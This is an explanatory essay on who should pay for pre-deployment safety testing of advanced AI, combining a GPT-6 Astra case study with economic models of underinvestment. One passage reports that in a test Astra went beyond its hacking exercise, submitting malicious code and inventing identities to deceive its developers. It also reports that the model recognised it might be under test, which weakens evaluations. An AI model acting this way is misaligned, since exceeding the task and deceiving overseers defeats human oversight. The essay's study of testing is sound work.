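# Public funding of pre-deployment safety testing for advanced AI systems

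## What is tested before release, and who pays now

Pre-deployment testing means checking an AI system for dangerous abilities, unsafe behaviour and weak safeguards before it is released. Developers, the companies that train and release advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test their own systems and often give outside firms and nonprofits early access to do the same. Government bodies also test these systems, chiefly the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, and taxpayers fund both.

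Testing is a form of mitigation, which means anything a developer or a government pays for that lowers the chance or size of a loss. Tests are useful mostly because they guide other mitigations. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from 2025, when several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

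### What testers look for

Tests for dangerous abilities measure what a system could do for someone who meant harm, such as breaking into a company's network or troubleshooting a failed virus experiment. Tests for unsafe behaviour measure what the system does when nobody has asked for harm, such as whether it deceives its user or goes beyond the job it was given. Tests of safeguards measure how well the system's protections hold against a tester playing a determined user. These protections include the model's training to refuse certain requests and separate filters that block dangerous answers.

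A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, and they often need different versions of the same model. The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how the tests fit together.

### One system, from early access to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in the model Astra. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for severe risks, a Critical model is roughly one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and said it would bring in government agencies and outside groups to test the model.

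OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes a test in which the company's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and a goal, but no hints. Astra produced a working attack in 29 hours. That attack worked on a build lacking some of the real product's protections, so the experts asked for one against the official release, which took another 12 hours. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges set on real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest tier. For biology, the system card reports that OpenAI used 322 questions about laboratory problems in virology from SecureBio, a nonprofit. Astra got 56% of them fully right, while 36 human virologists had averaged 22%.

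Testers often work with a version of the model whose safeguards the developer has reduced or removed, because refusals can hide what the model is able to do. Another of the biology tests had 60 questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI treated a score of 80%, the experts' consensus result, as the level for concern. Astra scored 63%, but it declined to answer many of the questions, and counting every refusal as correct raises the score to 90%. Its true ability lies somewhere between those figures, and so does the level for concern, so testing the ordinary version could not show whether the model had reached that level. The underlying ability matters because a user may find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. OpenAI therefore also ran its most sensitive biology tests on a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual refusals. *CAISI Signs Frontier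 AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers frequently supply CAISI with such versions too. Results from these versions describe what a model can do without its safeguards rather than what an ordinary customer will get.

To test for unsafe behaviour, AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises inside a simulation in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs Astra went after targets outside the exercise, submitting malicious code to a simulated open-source project and inventing identities to deceive its developers. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had three days to look for deception and sabotage and found low rates of both. Apollo put little weight on this result because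 the time was short and because Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting. Bengio and colleagues see a general problem in that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

OpenAI then had four private organisations attack Astra's safeguards, giving them more visibility into the filters than a customer would have. None found a jailbreak serious enough to meet the company's criteria. SecureBio's results were more mixed, with the protected version of Astra refusing 83% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and answering 95% of the harmless ones.

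The final decision on release was OpenAI's. Its Safety Advisory Group received an internal report on the safeguards and made a recommendation to the company's leadership. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI judged the risk of severe harm low enough to go ahead, and it began the release two days later. AISI only advises on such decisions. When the institute was new, techUK (2024) explained that AISI is not a regulator and that it offers its findings as early warnings rather than as certificates that a system is safe.

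### Three kinds of cost

Building a test is a fixed cost, which the builder pays once regardless of how many systems are tested. Running the test on one more system is a marginal cost. Delaying a release during testing is a different kind of cost, because much of it never appears in a tester's budget.

AISI's hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, shows how much the cost of building a test can differ from the cost of running it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building the network. SpecterOps, a private security firm, helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with the older GPT-6 Astra.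 Those sums cover the use of the model but not the staff who set up the runs and read the results. AISI published these results after both models were on sale, so they illustrate costs rather than a pre-deployment test.

If *F* is the cost of building a test, *m* the cost of running it on one system and *n* the number of systems that take it, the average cost per system is

*F*/*n* + *m*.

Suppose that Zero Energy cost $1 million to build (an invented round figure) and that each system gets 12 runs at $168, or about $2,000. Testing a single system then costs just over $1 million. Testing thirty costs about $35,000 each. Thirty is a realistic number. Scale AI, a private company working in partnership with CAISI, wrote a chemistry test of 600 questions and has run it on roughly 30 models, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports. (CAISSI is CAISI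 under a new, longer name.)

Tests have to be replaced, so the fixed cost of building them recurs. AISI had expected every model released in 2026 to fail Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. OpenAI has dropped several older tests because its models had come close to the maximum score. Models also learn the answers to tests that circulate widely, so Scale keeps its chemistry questions secret.

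Running a test can also be expensive. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a standard AI chip, not counting the computing used by the models that did the attacking. At an assumed price of a dollar an hour, that part would cost about $200,000.

Delay affects the developer, which cannot yet sell its product, and the customers waiting for it. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. Testing did not account for the whole delay, since the company spent some of the time strengthening the safeguards. In June 2026 OpenAI had also postponed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, offering the model only to a small group of vetted partners. In the Reuters report published by TechCentral as *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, the company objected that a lasting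 arrangement of this kind would keep useful tools from businesses and from the security professionals who defend networks. If public money paid for building and running tests, developers and customers would still bear the delay unless the money also made testing faster.

### Who tests, and with whose money

Developers do the largest share of the testing in the Astra case and pay for it from revenue and investors' capital.

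The outside evaluators include Irregular, a company, and SecureBio, a nonprofit. OpenAI names both in the system card, along with Apollo, but does not disclose whether it pays them, or how much. Whether or not it pays them, the developer controls what evaluators can see and for how long. Irregular publicly thanked OpenAI for the depth of testing it allowed.

Taxes fund the government testers. AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly does this work. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce and gets about $10 million a year, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. By May 2026 it had agreements with five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind,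 Microsoft and xAI), according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

### Who bears the losses

Whether this division of testing costs makes sense depends on who would be harmed if a dangerous system were released. Five terms from economics help describe who that would be.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| External loss | The part of a loss that falls on people other than the developer and its customers (economists call this a negative externality) | A bar's late music costs the neighbours their sleep and costs the bar nothing. |
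| Spread loss | An external loss divided among so many people that few of them have reason to sue, bargain or pay for prevention | A smoky bus dirties every window on its route, and no household loses enough to hire a lawyer. |
| Rare loss | A loss so infrequent that a developer may never see one, though its expected cost (its probability times its size) is large | Most families never have a house fire, but one fire can take everything a family owns. |
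| Borne share | The fraction of a loss that the developer itself expects to pay | A tenant who does $2,000 of damage and forfeits only a $200 deposit has a borne share of 10%. |
| Public good | Something that one user can use without leaving less for others, and from which others cannot easily be excluded | A street lamp lights the pavement for everyone who walks by. |

An external loss can fall on one victim or be spread across many people. If a criminal uses an AI system to shut down the computers of a hospital that isn't the developer's customer, the hospital knows what it has lost and has good reason to sue. If a wave of such crimes adds a dollar to everybody's insurance bill, hardly anyone will sue. The developer can still bear some of an external loss, because a court can make it pay for harm to strangers.

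Testing is only partly a public good. Anyone can read a published result without using it up, but the test's owner has to keep the questions away from the models for the test to stay useful.

### Requiring, carrying out and paying

People who call for "government testing" may want the government to require tests, carry them out, or pay for them. Britain separates these roles in its annual roadworthiness test for cars, which the law requires, private garages carry out, and car owners pay for.

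AISI's work on AI is nearly the reverse. The British government carries out the tests and pays the testers, but it does not require developers to take part. AISI gets early access to models under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. That access has proved fragile. In September 2026, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Britain announced the following month that it had secured access again.

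The United States has also chosen to test models without formally requiring it. An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had settled the details, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that they were still unpublished in September. Also in June, the government used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for all users. The power to block a release is separate from any of the three policies, but a developer that has seen the government use it may find an invitation to be tested hard to decline.

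A legislature could also require tests and leave developers to hire the testers, or a ministry could give grants to private evaluators and run no tests itself. An argument for one of these policies therefore does not necessarily support another. If a test costs $1 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm, somebody should run it, but the public need not fund it, because a law could require the developer to pay. Public funding is justified only if developers would buy too little testing on their own and making them pay for more would work worse than paying out of taxes.

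## Why a developer spends too little when losses are rare and fall on others

In the standard economic model, each extra dollar spent on preventing an accident lowers the expected loss by less than the one before, because the cheap and easy precautions run out. A sensible spender stops when another dollar would lower the expected loss by less than a dollar. A developer can follow this rule and still spend too little for society as a whole, because it counts only the part of the loss that it expects to pay.

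### From the rule to a formula

Let *m* be a developer's yearly spending on mitigation, *L* the full loss from a disaster, *s* the developer's borne share, and *p*(*m*) the yearly chance of the disaster at that level of spending. The developer chooses *m* to make its own expected cost as small as possible:

*m* + *p*(*m*) × *sL*.

The best choice for society minimises *m* + *p*(*m*) × *L*, which counts the loss in full no matter who suffers it.

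Getting numbers out of this requires an assumption about how quickly spending lowers the chance. A convenient one is

*p*(*m*) = *p*₀ × e^(−*m*/*k*).

Here *p*₀ is the yearly chance if nobody spends anything, and *k* measures, in dollars, how expensive safety is. Every additional *k* dollars spent cuts the remaining chance to about 37% of what it was. Halving the chance costs about 0.69 × *k*.

One more dollar then lowers the chance by *p*(*m*)/*k*, which saves the developer *p*(*m*) × *sL*/*k*. The developer stops when that saving equals one dollar. Solving for *m* gives

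*m*\* = *k* × ln(*p*₀*sL*/*k*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Setting *s* to 1 gives society's optimum, *k* × ln(*p*₀*L*/*k*). If *p*₀*sL* is smaller than *k*, the logarithm is negative. Even the first dollar then saves the developer less than a dollar, so it spends nothing.

A developer that spends anything spends *k* × ln(1/*s*) less than the social optimum, regardless of the size of the disaster. As *s*, the developer's share of the loss, shrinks, the remaining expected harm grows faster than this shortfall. At the developer's chosen level of spending, society faces an expected loss of *k*/*s* a year, compared with *k* at the optimum, so a developer that bears a fifth of the loss leaves five times as much expected harm as it should.

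### A worked example

Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, its chance without mitigation is 1% a year, and *k* is $100 million. These figures are invented for illustration. Without mitigation, society loses an average of $1 billion a year.

| Who decides | Loss it counts | Yearly spending | Yearly chance that remains | Society's total expected cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
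| Someone who counts everybody's losses | $100bn | $230m | 0.1% | $330m |
| A fully liable developer that owns only $50bn | $50bn | $161m | 0.2% | $361m |
| A developer with a borne share of 20% | $20bn | $69m | 0.5% | $569m |
| A developer with a borne share of 5% | $5bn | nothing | 1% | $1,000m |

The last column adds the spending to the remaining expected loss. The developer with a 5% share of the loss spends nothing, even though the first $69 million would halve the chance of a loss and save society $500 million a year. Its own expected payment is only $50 million a year, so spending $69 million would save it only $25 million.

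How far the developer falls short depends heavily on *k*. If safety were ten times cheaper, with *k* at $10 million, the developer with a 5% share would spend $16 million, while the best amount for society would be $46 million. If *k* were $1 billion or more, nobody should spend anything, because mitigation would cost more than it saved. A developer that bears only a small share of the loss may therefore still spend something on safety, but it will spend too little whenever mitigation is worth buying at all.

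### Why the borne share may be small

*Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) traces the losses from AI tools that write code. If a tool writes code with a security flaw, the programmers who use it end up with worse software. The people who later use that software suffer most, and they may never have used the tool themselves. They will struggle to hold the tool's developer responsible, partly because the programmers who failed to check the code may also be liable.

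Such harm is also often spread across many people. Kolt points to the Equifax breach, in which a flaw in widely used software exposed the financial records of 143 million people. The flaw had nothing to do with AI, but it shows how widely the harm from a single flaw can spread. If each of those people had lost $10, the total loss would have been $1.43 billion.

Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm arrives late or is hard to trace to its source. The US Council of Economic Advisers made a similar point about computer security in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), warning that companies may rationally underinvest because attacks on them also hurt others. This evidence supports a borne share below 100% but doesn't show whether it is closer to 5% or to 50%. In the worked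 example, the developer spends nothing at 5% and $161 million at 50%.

### When damages exceed everything the developer owns

Even if a court holds a developer liable for all the harm it caused, victims can collect no more than the company has. A defendant that cannot pay the full damages is called judgment-proof. A company with $50 billion has the same financial reason to avoid a $100 billion disaster as a $500 billion one, since either would bankrupt it.

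In the worked example, this company spends $161 million, about 70% of the optimum. A company with limited assets has less incentive to spend when the same expected loss comes from a rarer, larger disaster. Suppose the disaster would cost $1 trillion and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. Without mitigation, society still expects to lose $1 billion a year, and its optimum is still $230 million. But the developer's own expected payment falls from $500 million a year to $50 million, and it spends nothing.

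*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies the judgment-proof problem to advanced AI, also reports a counterargument from the economist Beard. If an accident would bankrupt a company, the money it has already spent on precautions is money it can no longer lose in court. The company therefore gets precautions at a discount, and in theory it could even take too much care. But the discount equals the chance of the accident, so when that chance is 1% or less, a dollar of precaution still costs the developer at least 99 cents. Beard's point therefore makes almost no difference for rare disasters.

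A more important exception is mitigation that makes a disaster smaller instead of less likely, such as monitoring that catches misuse early. Suppose the chance stays at 1% and spending shrinks the $100 billion loss at the same rate as it shrank the chance before. The company with $50 billion could do nothing and expect to pay $500 million a year, or it could spend $230 million to cut the loss to $10 billion, which it could afford to pay, for a total expected cost of $330 million. It chooses to spend the $230 million, which is exactly the socially best amount. A company with $30 billion expects to pay only $300 million a year if it does nothing, so it does nothing. With this kind of mitigation, a developer's wealth can determine whether it takes full care or none, and the dividing line here is about $33 billion.

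### Learning from years without a disaster

The developer in these examples knows the chance of disaster, but a real developer has to estimate it from very little data, because disasters are rare. If the yearly chance is 1%, the probability of ten years without a disaster is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the probability is 0.990. These probabilities are so close that ten years without a disaster barely help to tell the two cases apart. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally plausible would end the decade 52% confident in the lower one. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 325 years without a disaster.

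A developer that believes the chance is 0.1% expects to lose only $100 million a year, even if it is fully liable and able to pay. That equals *k*, so it spends nothing. If the true chance is 1%, society loses $1 billion a year on average. Full liability does not prevent this mistake, because the developer already counts the whole loss and has only got the chance wrong.

A developer that reasons carefully would cut its spending only slightly after years without a disaster. If it started undecided between a 1% and a 0.1% yearly chance of disaster, it would spend $170 million in the first year and $167 million after ten quiet years. But a developer that starts out overconfident sees no evidence against its view until a disaster happens. Overestimates of the risk are easier to correct. If the yearly chance were 10%, ten quiet years would have a probability of only 35%, so a developer that believed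 this would soon have reason to doubt it.

All these calculations assume that the risk stays the same for a decade, which probably doesn't hold for AI. GPT-6 Astra came out within months of GPT-5.6 and solved more than twice as many of Irregular's hacking challenges, so a clean record with the older model is weak evidence about the risk from the newer one.

### What more detailed models add

Several published models replace the simple spending decision with something closer to how companies use AI. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, study companies that put AI agents to work and decide how much effort to spend on checking the results. Each company bears a fraction ϑ (the Greek letter theta) of the harm that unchecked work does to society. It keeps adding effort until

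cost of a little more checking = ϑ × harm that the extra checking prevents.

The best choice for society has ϑ equal to 1. As ϑ approaches zero, so does the effort.

Suppose instead that the cost of each additional unit of checking rises in proportion to the amount already done, and that each unit prevents the same amount of harm. A company that bears 5% of the harm then does 5% of the ideal amount of checking, whereas the developer with a 5% share in the worked example did none. The company underinvests under both sets of assumptions, but the exact zero results from the formula assumed for *p*(*m*) in the worked example.

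Catalini and colleagues also assume that checking costs more the longer a mistake takes to become apparent. Under that assumption, companies have the least reason to look for slow and hidden harms. The result about ϑ appears in a footnote, in a section that sketches extensions and leaves their full treatment to a later version of the paper. It is an argument about incentives and includes no data on how much checking companies do.

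#### Using too much AI

A company can also reduce its risk by using less AI. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a company that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. Wider deployment gives attackers more ways in and makes a successful attack more damaging, so a company that pays for its own breaches has good reason to limit deployment. An improvement in AI can even lead a company with high breach costs to deploy less of it, if using the better system means giving it broader access to the company's data and software.

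The restraint is too weak when breaches also hurt outsiders. If outsiders lose *e* dollars for every dollar the company loses, the company bears only 1/(1 + *e*) of the total loss. The best policy for society is the one the company would choose if breaches cost it 1 + *e* times as much.

Choi illustrates this with index numbers based on IBM's figures for the cost of data breaches by industry and on assumed values of *e*. The financial company in the example bears half the loss from a breach. According to Choi's formulas, it deploys AI at a level of 1.84, compared with a social optimum of 0.53 and the 4 it would choose if there were no cyber risk. It spends 0.58 on security for each unit of AI deployed, less than half the ideal of 1.24.

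Yet the company's total security spending, 1.07, is higher than the 0.65 that would be best for society, because the company has so much more AI to defend. A large safety budget is therefore poor evidence that a company is spending enough for the risk it takes on.

If a regulator could limit deployment but not improve security, the best level of deployment would fall further, to 0.26. For a healthcare company that bears 40% of the loss, it would be zero. These results depend on the assumed values of *e*, and the companies in Choi's model are AI users worried about data breaches. The model helps identify the direction of the error but cannot be used to calculate how much OpenAI or Anthropic should spend.

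#### Safety along the supply chain

Developers often sell their models to other companies, which build products with them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one such developer and several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

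The provider suffers no such loss in the main version of the model. It still has a reason to make the chatbot safer, because the agencies will pay more for a safer one. But it must bargain over the price and gets only part of the gain, so it may invest less than would maximise the whole industry's profit. Suppose the provider gets half the gain through flat subscription fees, and the benefit of its safety work grows with the square root of the amount it does. Under Tsoy's formulas, the provider then invests about a quarter of the ideal amount for the industry, as long as the agencies are still adding safety work of their own.

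Competition among the agencies, by contrast, raises their spending on safety. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take business from its rivals. The agency counts that business as a gain, although much of it only moves from one firm to another. The agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. With five agencies and moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each agency's incentive to cut these costs is 2.3 times as strong as the industry's. That incentive is still slightly weaker than would be best for the firms and their consumers together, but fiercer competition can make it stronger than that.

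This qualifies the idea that markets neglect safety. It applies to mistakes that hurt the firms themselves, through fines or lost reputation, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophes. Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If the law only moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider, safety does not change, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. Prices can pass on a loss in this way only when someone in the chain has to pay for it, so no fee will reflect a loss that falls entirely on strangers.

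The model also implies that public funding may displace private spending on safety. When the provider does more safety work, the agencies do less, and total safety stays the same until the agencies have stopped altogether. Similarly, the developer with a 20% share in the worked example wants $69 million of mitigation. If a government pays for $50 million of the same work, the developer cuts its own spending to $19 million and the total remains $69 million. To reach society's optimum, the government would have to pay for all $230 million.

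Public money avoids this problem when developers would have spent nothing without it. It can also avoid the problem by changing what developers believe. If a test convinces an overconfident developer that the chance of disaster is as high as 1%, the developer has a reason to spend more of its own money.

### Reputation, customers and shared danger

A developer that caused a disaster might lose customers and investors as well as a court case. In the formula, the value of this lost reputation, *R*, raises the loss that the developer counts to *sL* + *R*. For the developer with a 5% share, an *R* of $15 billion would raise spending from nothing to $69 million, and an *R* of $95 billion would raise it to the full $230 million. In principle, reputation could therefore solve the whole problem if the company were valuable enough. OpenAI tested Astra for weeks and added extra safeguards before releasing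 it, which suggests that it had something to lose.

But people can punish a developer only for a disaster that they trace to it. If they could trace only one in five such disasters, the expected value of that $95 billion would fall to $19 billion, and spending would fall from $230 million to $88 million. A company's reputation is also one of its assets, and it is worth nothing to shareholders if damages bankrupt the company. A judgment-proof developer therefore still cannot lose more than everything it has. The objection is strongest for visible failures of a well-known product and weakest for crimes in which nobody can establish which AI system helped.

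Customers will also pay for protection against their own losses. If customers in the worked example expect to bear 10% of the loss and the developer bears 5%, the developer can charge customers for protecting them, so it acts as if it bore 15% and spends $41 million. The remaining 85% still falls on people who are not part of the sale.

Even that calculation assumes that customers can recognise a safer product. Kolt argues that programmers may be unable to judge the security of the code an AI tool writes, and so will not pay more for a safer tool. They may not even ask for one if they doubt any developer can supply it. Catalini and colleagues expect careful companies to lose business to cheap, careless ones when buyers cannot tell their work apart.

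Mitigation also burdens customers, who wait longer for new models and sometimes have legitimate work blocked by safeguards. The protected version of Astra failed to answer about 5% of the harmless biology requests in SecureBio's test. The simple formula leaves out this burden, so it overstates what developers ought to spend. Suppose each dollar a developer spends on mitigation imposes another dollar's worth of delay and inconvenience on its customers, and the developer ignores this. The socially optimal spending then falls from $230 million to $161 million, which is still more than twice what a developer with a 20% share would spend. In general, a developer spends too little only if it bears a smaller share of the loss than of the cost of preventing it. That condition may not hold when preventing a minor harm requires a long delay.

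The remaining objection is that the worst disasters would also harm developers. Suppose that a disaster would kill everyone, and that a developer has 5,000 staff and owners whose lives it values at $10 million each. It counts their deaths as a $50 billion loss, even if no court survives to award damages. With the same *p*₀ and *k* as before, it spends $161 million, so the danger to its own staff and owners gives it a substantial incentive.

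For society, the same disaster would mean losing about 8 billion lives. At $10 million each, the formula puts optimal spending at about $1.6 billion, ten times the developer's optimum. The developer would stop spending while the chance of killing everyone was still 0.2% a year. The formula's exact figures are unreliable for a loss this extreme, but the gap exists because the developer counts only 5,000 of the deaths. Competition over release dates can make the developer even less cautious.

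Many smaller disasters, such as a wave of cybercrime that ruins other companies, would not endanger the developer, so shared danger gives it no reason to prevent them. Even when a developer does share the danger, it may underestimate the risk. If the developer in this example thought the chance was 0.1% a year, it would expect to lose $50 million a year, which is less than *k*, and would spend nothing.

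## Why testing in particular may need public money

A government can correct a developer's underspending without spending public money. It can tax the harm, require mitigation by law, or let courts award damages. Underspending alone therefore doesn't justify public funding.

Testing may need public money for two reasons. One set of tests can serve many developers and the public, so it is worth less to any single buyer than to everyone together. Tests also produce information that a government may need before it can set a sensible tax or rule. Competition complicates both arguments, because a developer in a hurry may skip even a free test.

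### One set of tests, many users

Suppose, for illustration, that a new set of biology tests would cost $30 million to build and would save each of five developers $10 million by letting each drop its own cruder tests. No developer would pay for the set alone, but together the five would save $50 million, which is $20 million more than the set costs. Deciding whether a public good like this is worth its cost requires adding up the benefits to all its users, rather than asking only whether one buyer values it above its price, as is enough for an ordinary good.

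The formal version comes from Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. They treat a system's score on a test as its true quality plus two kinds of error:

score = quality + bias + noise/*B*.

Bias arises, for example, when a system has already seen the questions in its training data. *B* is the test's validity, and when it halves, the random part of the error doubles. A producer can raise *B* by investing in better questions, but it captures only a fraction *α* of what the improvement is worth to society. It keeps investing until

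*α* × value of a little more validity = cost of a little more validity.

A producer invests the ideal amount for society in a test when it captures all of the test's value (*α* = 1). The reasoning is the same as for the borne share, with a benefit in place of a loss. If the value of a test grows with the square root of the money invested in it, a producer that captures a fifth of the value invests only 4% of the ideal amount.

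Producers plausibly capture less than the full value of a test, but how much less is unclear. Esposito and Zhang list the size of *α* as an open question.

They also expect testing to cost more over time. A question can distinguish between the best systems only if it is about as hard as those systems can manage, so each generation needs harder questions, which fewer people can write. Their evidence comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI systems. Its workers typically earn more per hour than in their main jobs, and this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The data are consistent with the claim that hard questions are expensive, but don't show that too few are being bought.

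### Why the developers might not pool their money

The five developers in the example could each pay $6 million and come out $4 million ahead. One might hold back and hope the others went ahead without it, since four developers paying $7.5 million each would still gain. But the pool can refuse to test the systems of any developer that hasn't paid. Esposito and Zhang say that nobody can be excluded from the best tests, yet they also recommend keeping the live questions secret, which would let whoever holds the questions turn a developer away. On these numbers, the developers can fund the tests themselves, and taxpayers should not have to provide the $30 million.

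Benefits to outsiders change the answer. Suppose a better set of tests costs $60 million, saves each developer the same $10 million, and also spares the public $40 million of expected harm. The tests are worth $90 million in all, but the pool will pay no more than $50 million. The public can't easily join the pool, because the benefit is spread across 40 million people who each gain only a dollar. A subsidy of slightly more than $10 million would close the gap, so even here the argument supports publicly funding only part of the cost. A law requiring developers to buy the better tests could also close the gap, at a net cost of $2 million to each developer. Benefits to outsiders therefore support requiring tests about as well as they support paying for them.

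Another obstacle, harder to remove by law, is that companies can't buy some of the knowledge a good test requires, even if they pool their money. The best people to design a test of whether an AI system would help someone build a weapon are those who know which steps are difficult, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. This is a reason for the government to do some of the work, although it could still charge developers for it.

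Developers running a pool would also choose the questions their systems are tested on. Esposito and Zhang add this to their model by letting a company put effort into shifting a test towards what its systems do well. The company gains more from this effort when more depends on the score and when the test's designers are easier to influence. It does not need to tamper with results, because leaving out a subject its systems handle badly has the same effect.

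This last point is an argument against requiring tests without doing anything else. A legal requirement makes every score matter more, which increases the reward for manipulating the test unless somebody independent controls the questions. A requirement would also create paying customers for commercial testers, who could spread the cost of one set of tests over many developers. But a tester that depends on developers for its income has a reason to please them. Esposito and Zhang call for publicly funded institutes that are legally protected from the companies they test. Of all the models in this section, theirs most directly supports public funding. It doesn't settle whether the money should come from general taxation or a compulsory charge on developers, because either could pay for an independent institute.

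### What a test is worth to the developer

The value of information from a test is how much better decisions turn out, on average, because someone ran the test first. A test has no such value if its result would not change any decision.

Suppose an AI system would bring $1 billion of benefits, of which the developer would earn $300 million, but has a 10% chance of being dangerous and also doing $5 billion of harm. Releasing it untested would be worth $500 million to society on average. A perfect test would let society block the release if the system were dangerous, raising the average gain to $900 million, so the test is worth $400 million to society.

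If the developer instead bears 5% of the harm, it loses $250 million by releasing a dangerous system but still earns $300 million. It would release the system whatever the test showed, so the test is worth nothing to the developer.

Paying for a safety test may achieve little if the government then leaves the release decision to the developer. The result has to reach someone who will act on it, such as a regulator who can stop the release, or customers and courts that can make it unprofitable.

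### When developer and regulator disagree about the danger

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) starts from the fact that well-informed people disagree about how harmful AI systems will be. Its model has one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its system to everyone or run a beta test by releasing it to a limited number of users. The test may reveal how much harm the system does to people other than its users. In the second period, the developer releases the system widely or withdraws it. The developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, but the regulator can't tell how optimistic the developer is.

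The textbook remedy is to tax the developer for whatever harm its system does. This works if the developer and the regulator hold the same beliefs about that harm. But suppose the developer would earn $1 billion from a release, and the regulator expects $2 billion of harm while the developer expects only $500 million. The developer then expects to keep $500 million after tax, so it releases the system. Full liability has the same weakness when the developer is overconfident.

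Taxing the *expected* harm in advance, at the regulator's figure, does better. The developer would face a $2 billion bill on $1 billion of revenue, and it would hold the system back. (A full version of this tax also adjusts for the harm that the developer expects to suffer itself.) The remaining trouble is with the beta test. An optimistic developer overrates the chance of a clean result, so it overrates the value of testing and wants to expose too many people. The best number of test users is

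*κ* × (*αΛN*/*κ*)^(1/(1−*α*)).

*N* is the population, and *κ* is the number of users that would make the test certain to reveal something. *α* (unrelated to the one in Esposito and Zhang's model) describes how quickly a larger test becomes more informative. *Λ* is the expected gain from learning, divided by the cost of exposing one more person. If *α* is one half, the number of test users grows with the square of *Λ*. A developer that expects three times as much gain from learning as the regulator does will then want nine times as many test users.

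In principle a further tax could correct this, but the regulator would have to know what the developer believes. It can't rely on asking, because developers could lower their tax by overstating their worry. If the regulator sets one rate for all developers, the rate will suit the average developer but be too high or too low for the others.

Guerreiro and colleagues' solution has two stages. In the first, the regulator allows a full release if it expects little harm, and otherwise sets a maximum number of test users. In the second, it reviews the test results and either allows the wider release or orders the system withdrawn. This approach reaches the optimum because every developer in the model wants at least as many test users as the regulator does. Each developer therefore tests with the maximum number allowed, which is the number the regulator wants, and the regulator doesn't need to know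 what any developer thinks. The rule still works when a developer is judgment-proof, whereas a tax on actual harm does not.

The "optimum" here is the best outcome according to the regulator's beliefs, so if the regulator is too pessimistic, the policy will hold back useful systems. The argument also assumes that developers are more optimistic than the regulator. A developer that is more worried than its regulator might test on fewer people than the limit allows, and a limit cannot make it test on more.

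Guerreiro and colleagues' model supports requiring tests but barely addresses how to pay for them. It leaves out the fixed cost of a test, which a public programme would cover. The outcome in the model also does not depend on who pays. The researchers mention in a footnote that a large enough subsidy for developers that choose the right test size would work as well as the rule, and show in an appendix that a tax confiscating the revenue of those that choose the wrong size would too.

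A beta test also differs somewhat from the testing that AISI does. The paper's real-world example is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model to real users in April 2026. A closed laboratory test exposes almost nobody. Its nearest equivalent in the paper's model is the case where *α* is close to zero, so that a tiny sample reveals everything. There is then no disagreement over the number of test users, and the rule loses most of its advantage over a tax set in advance.

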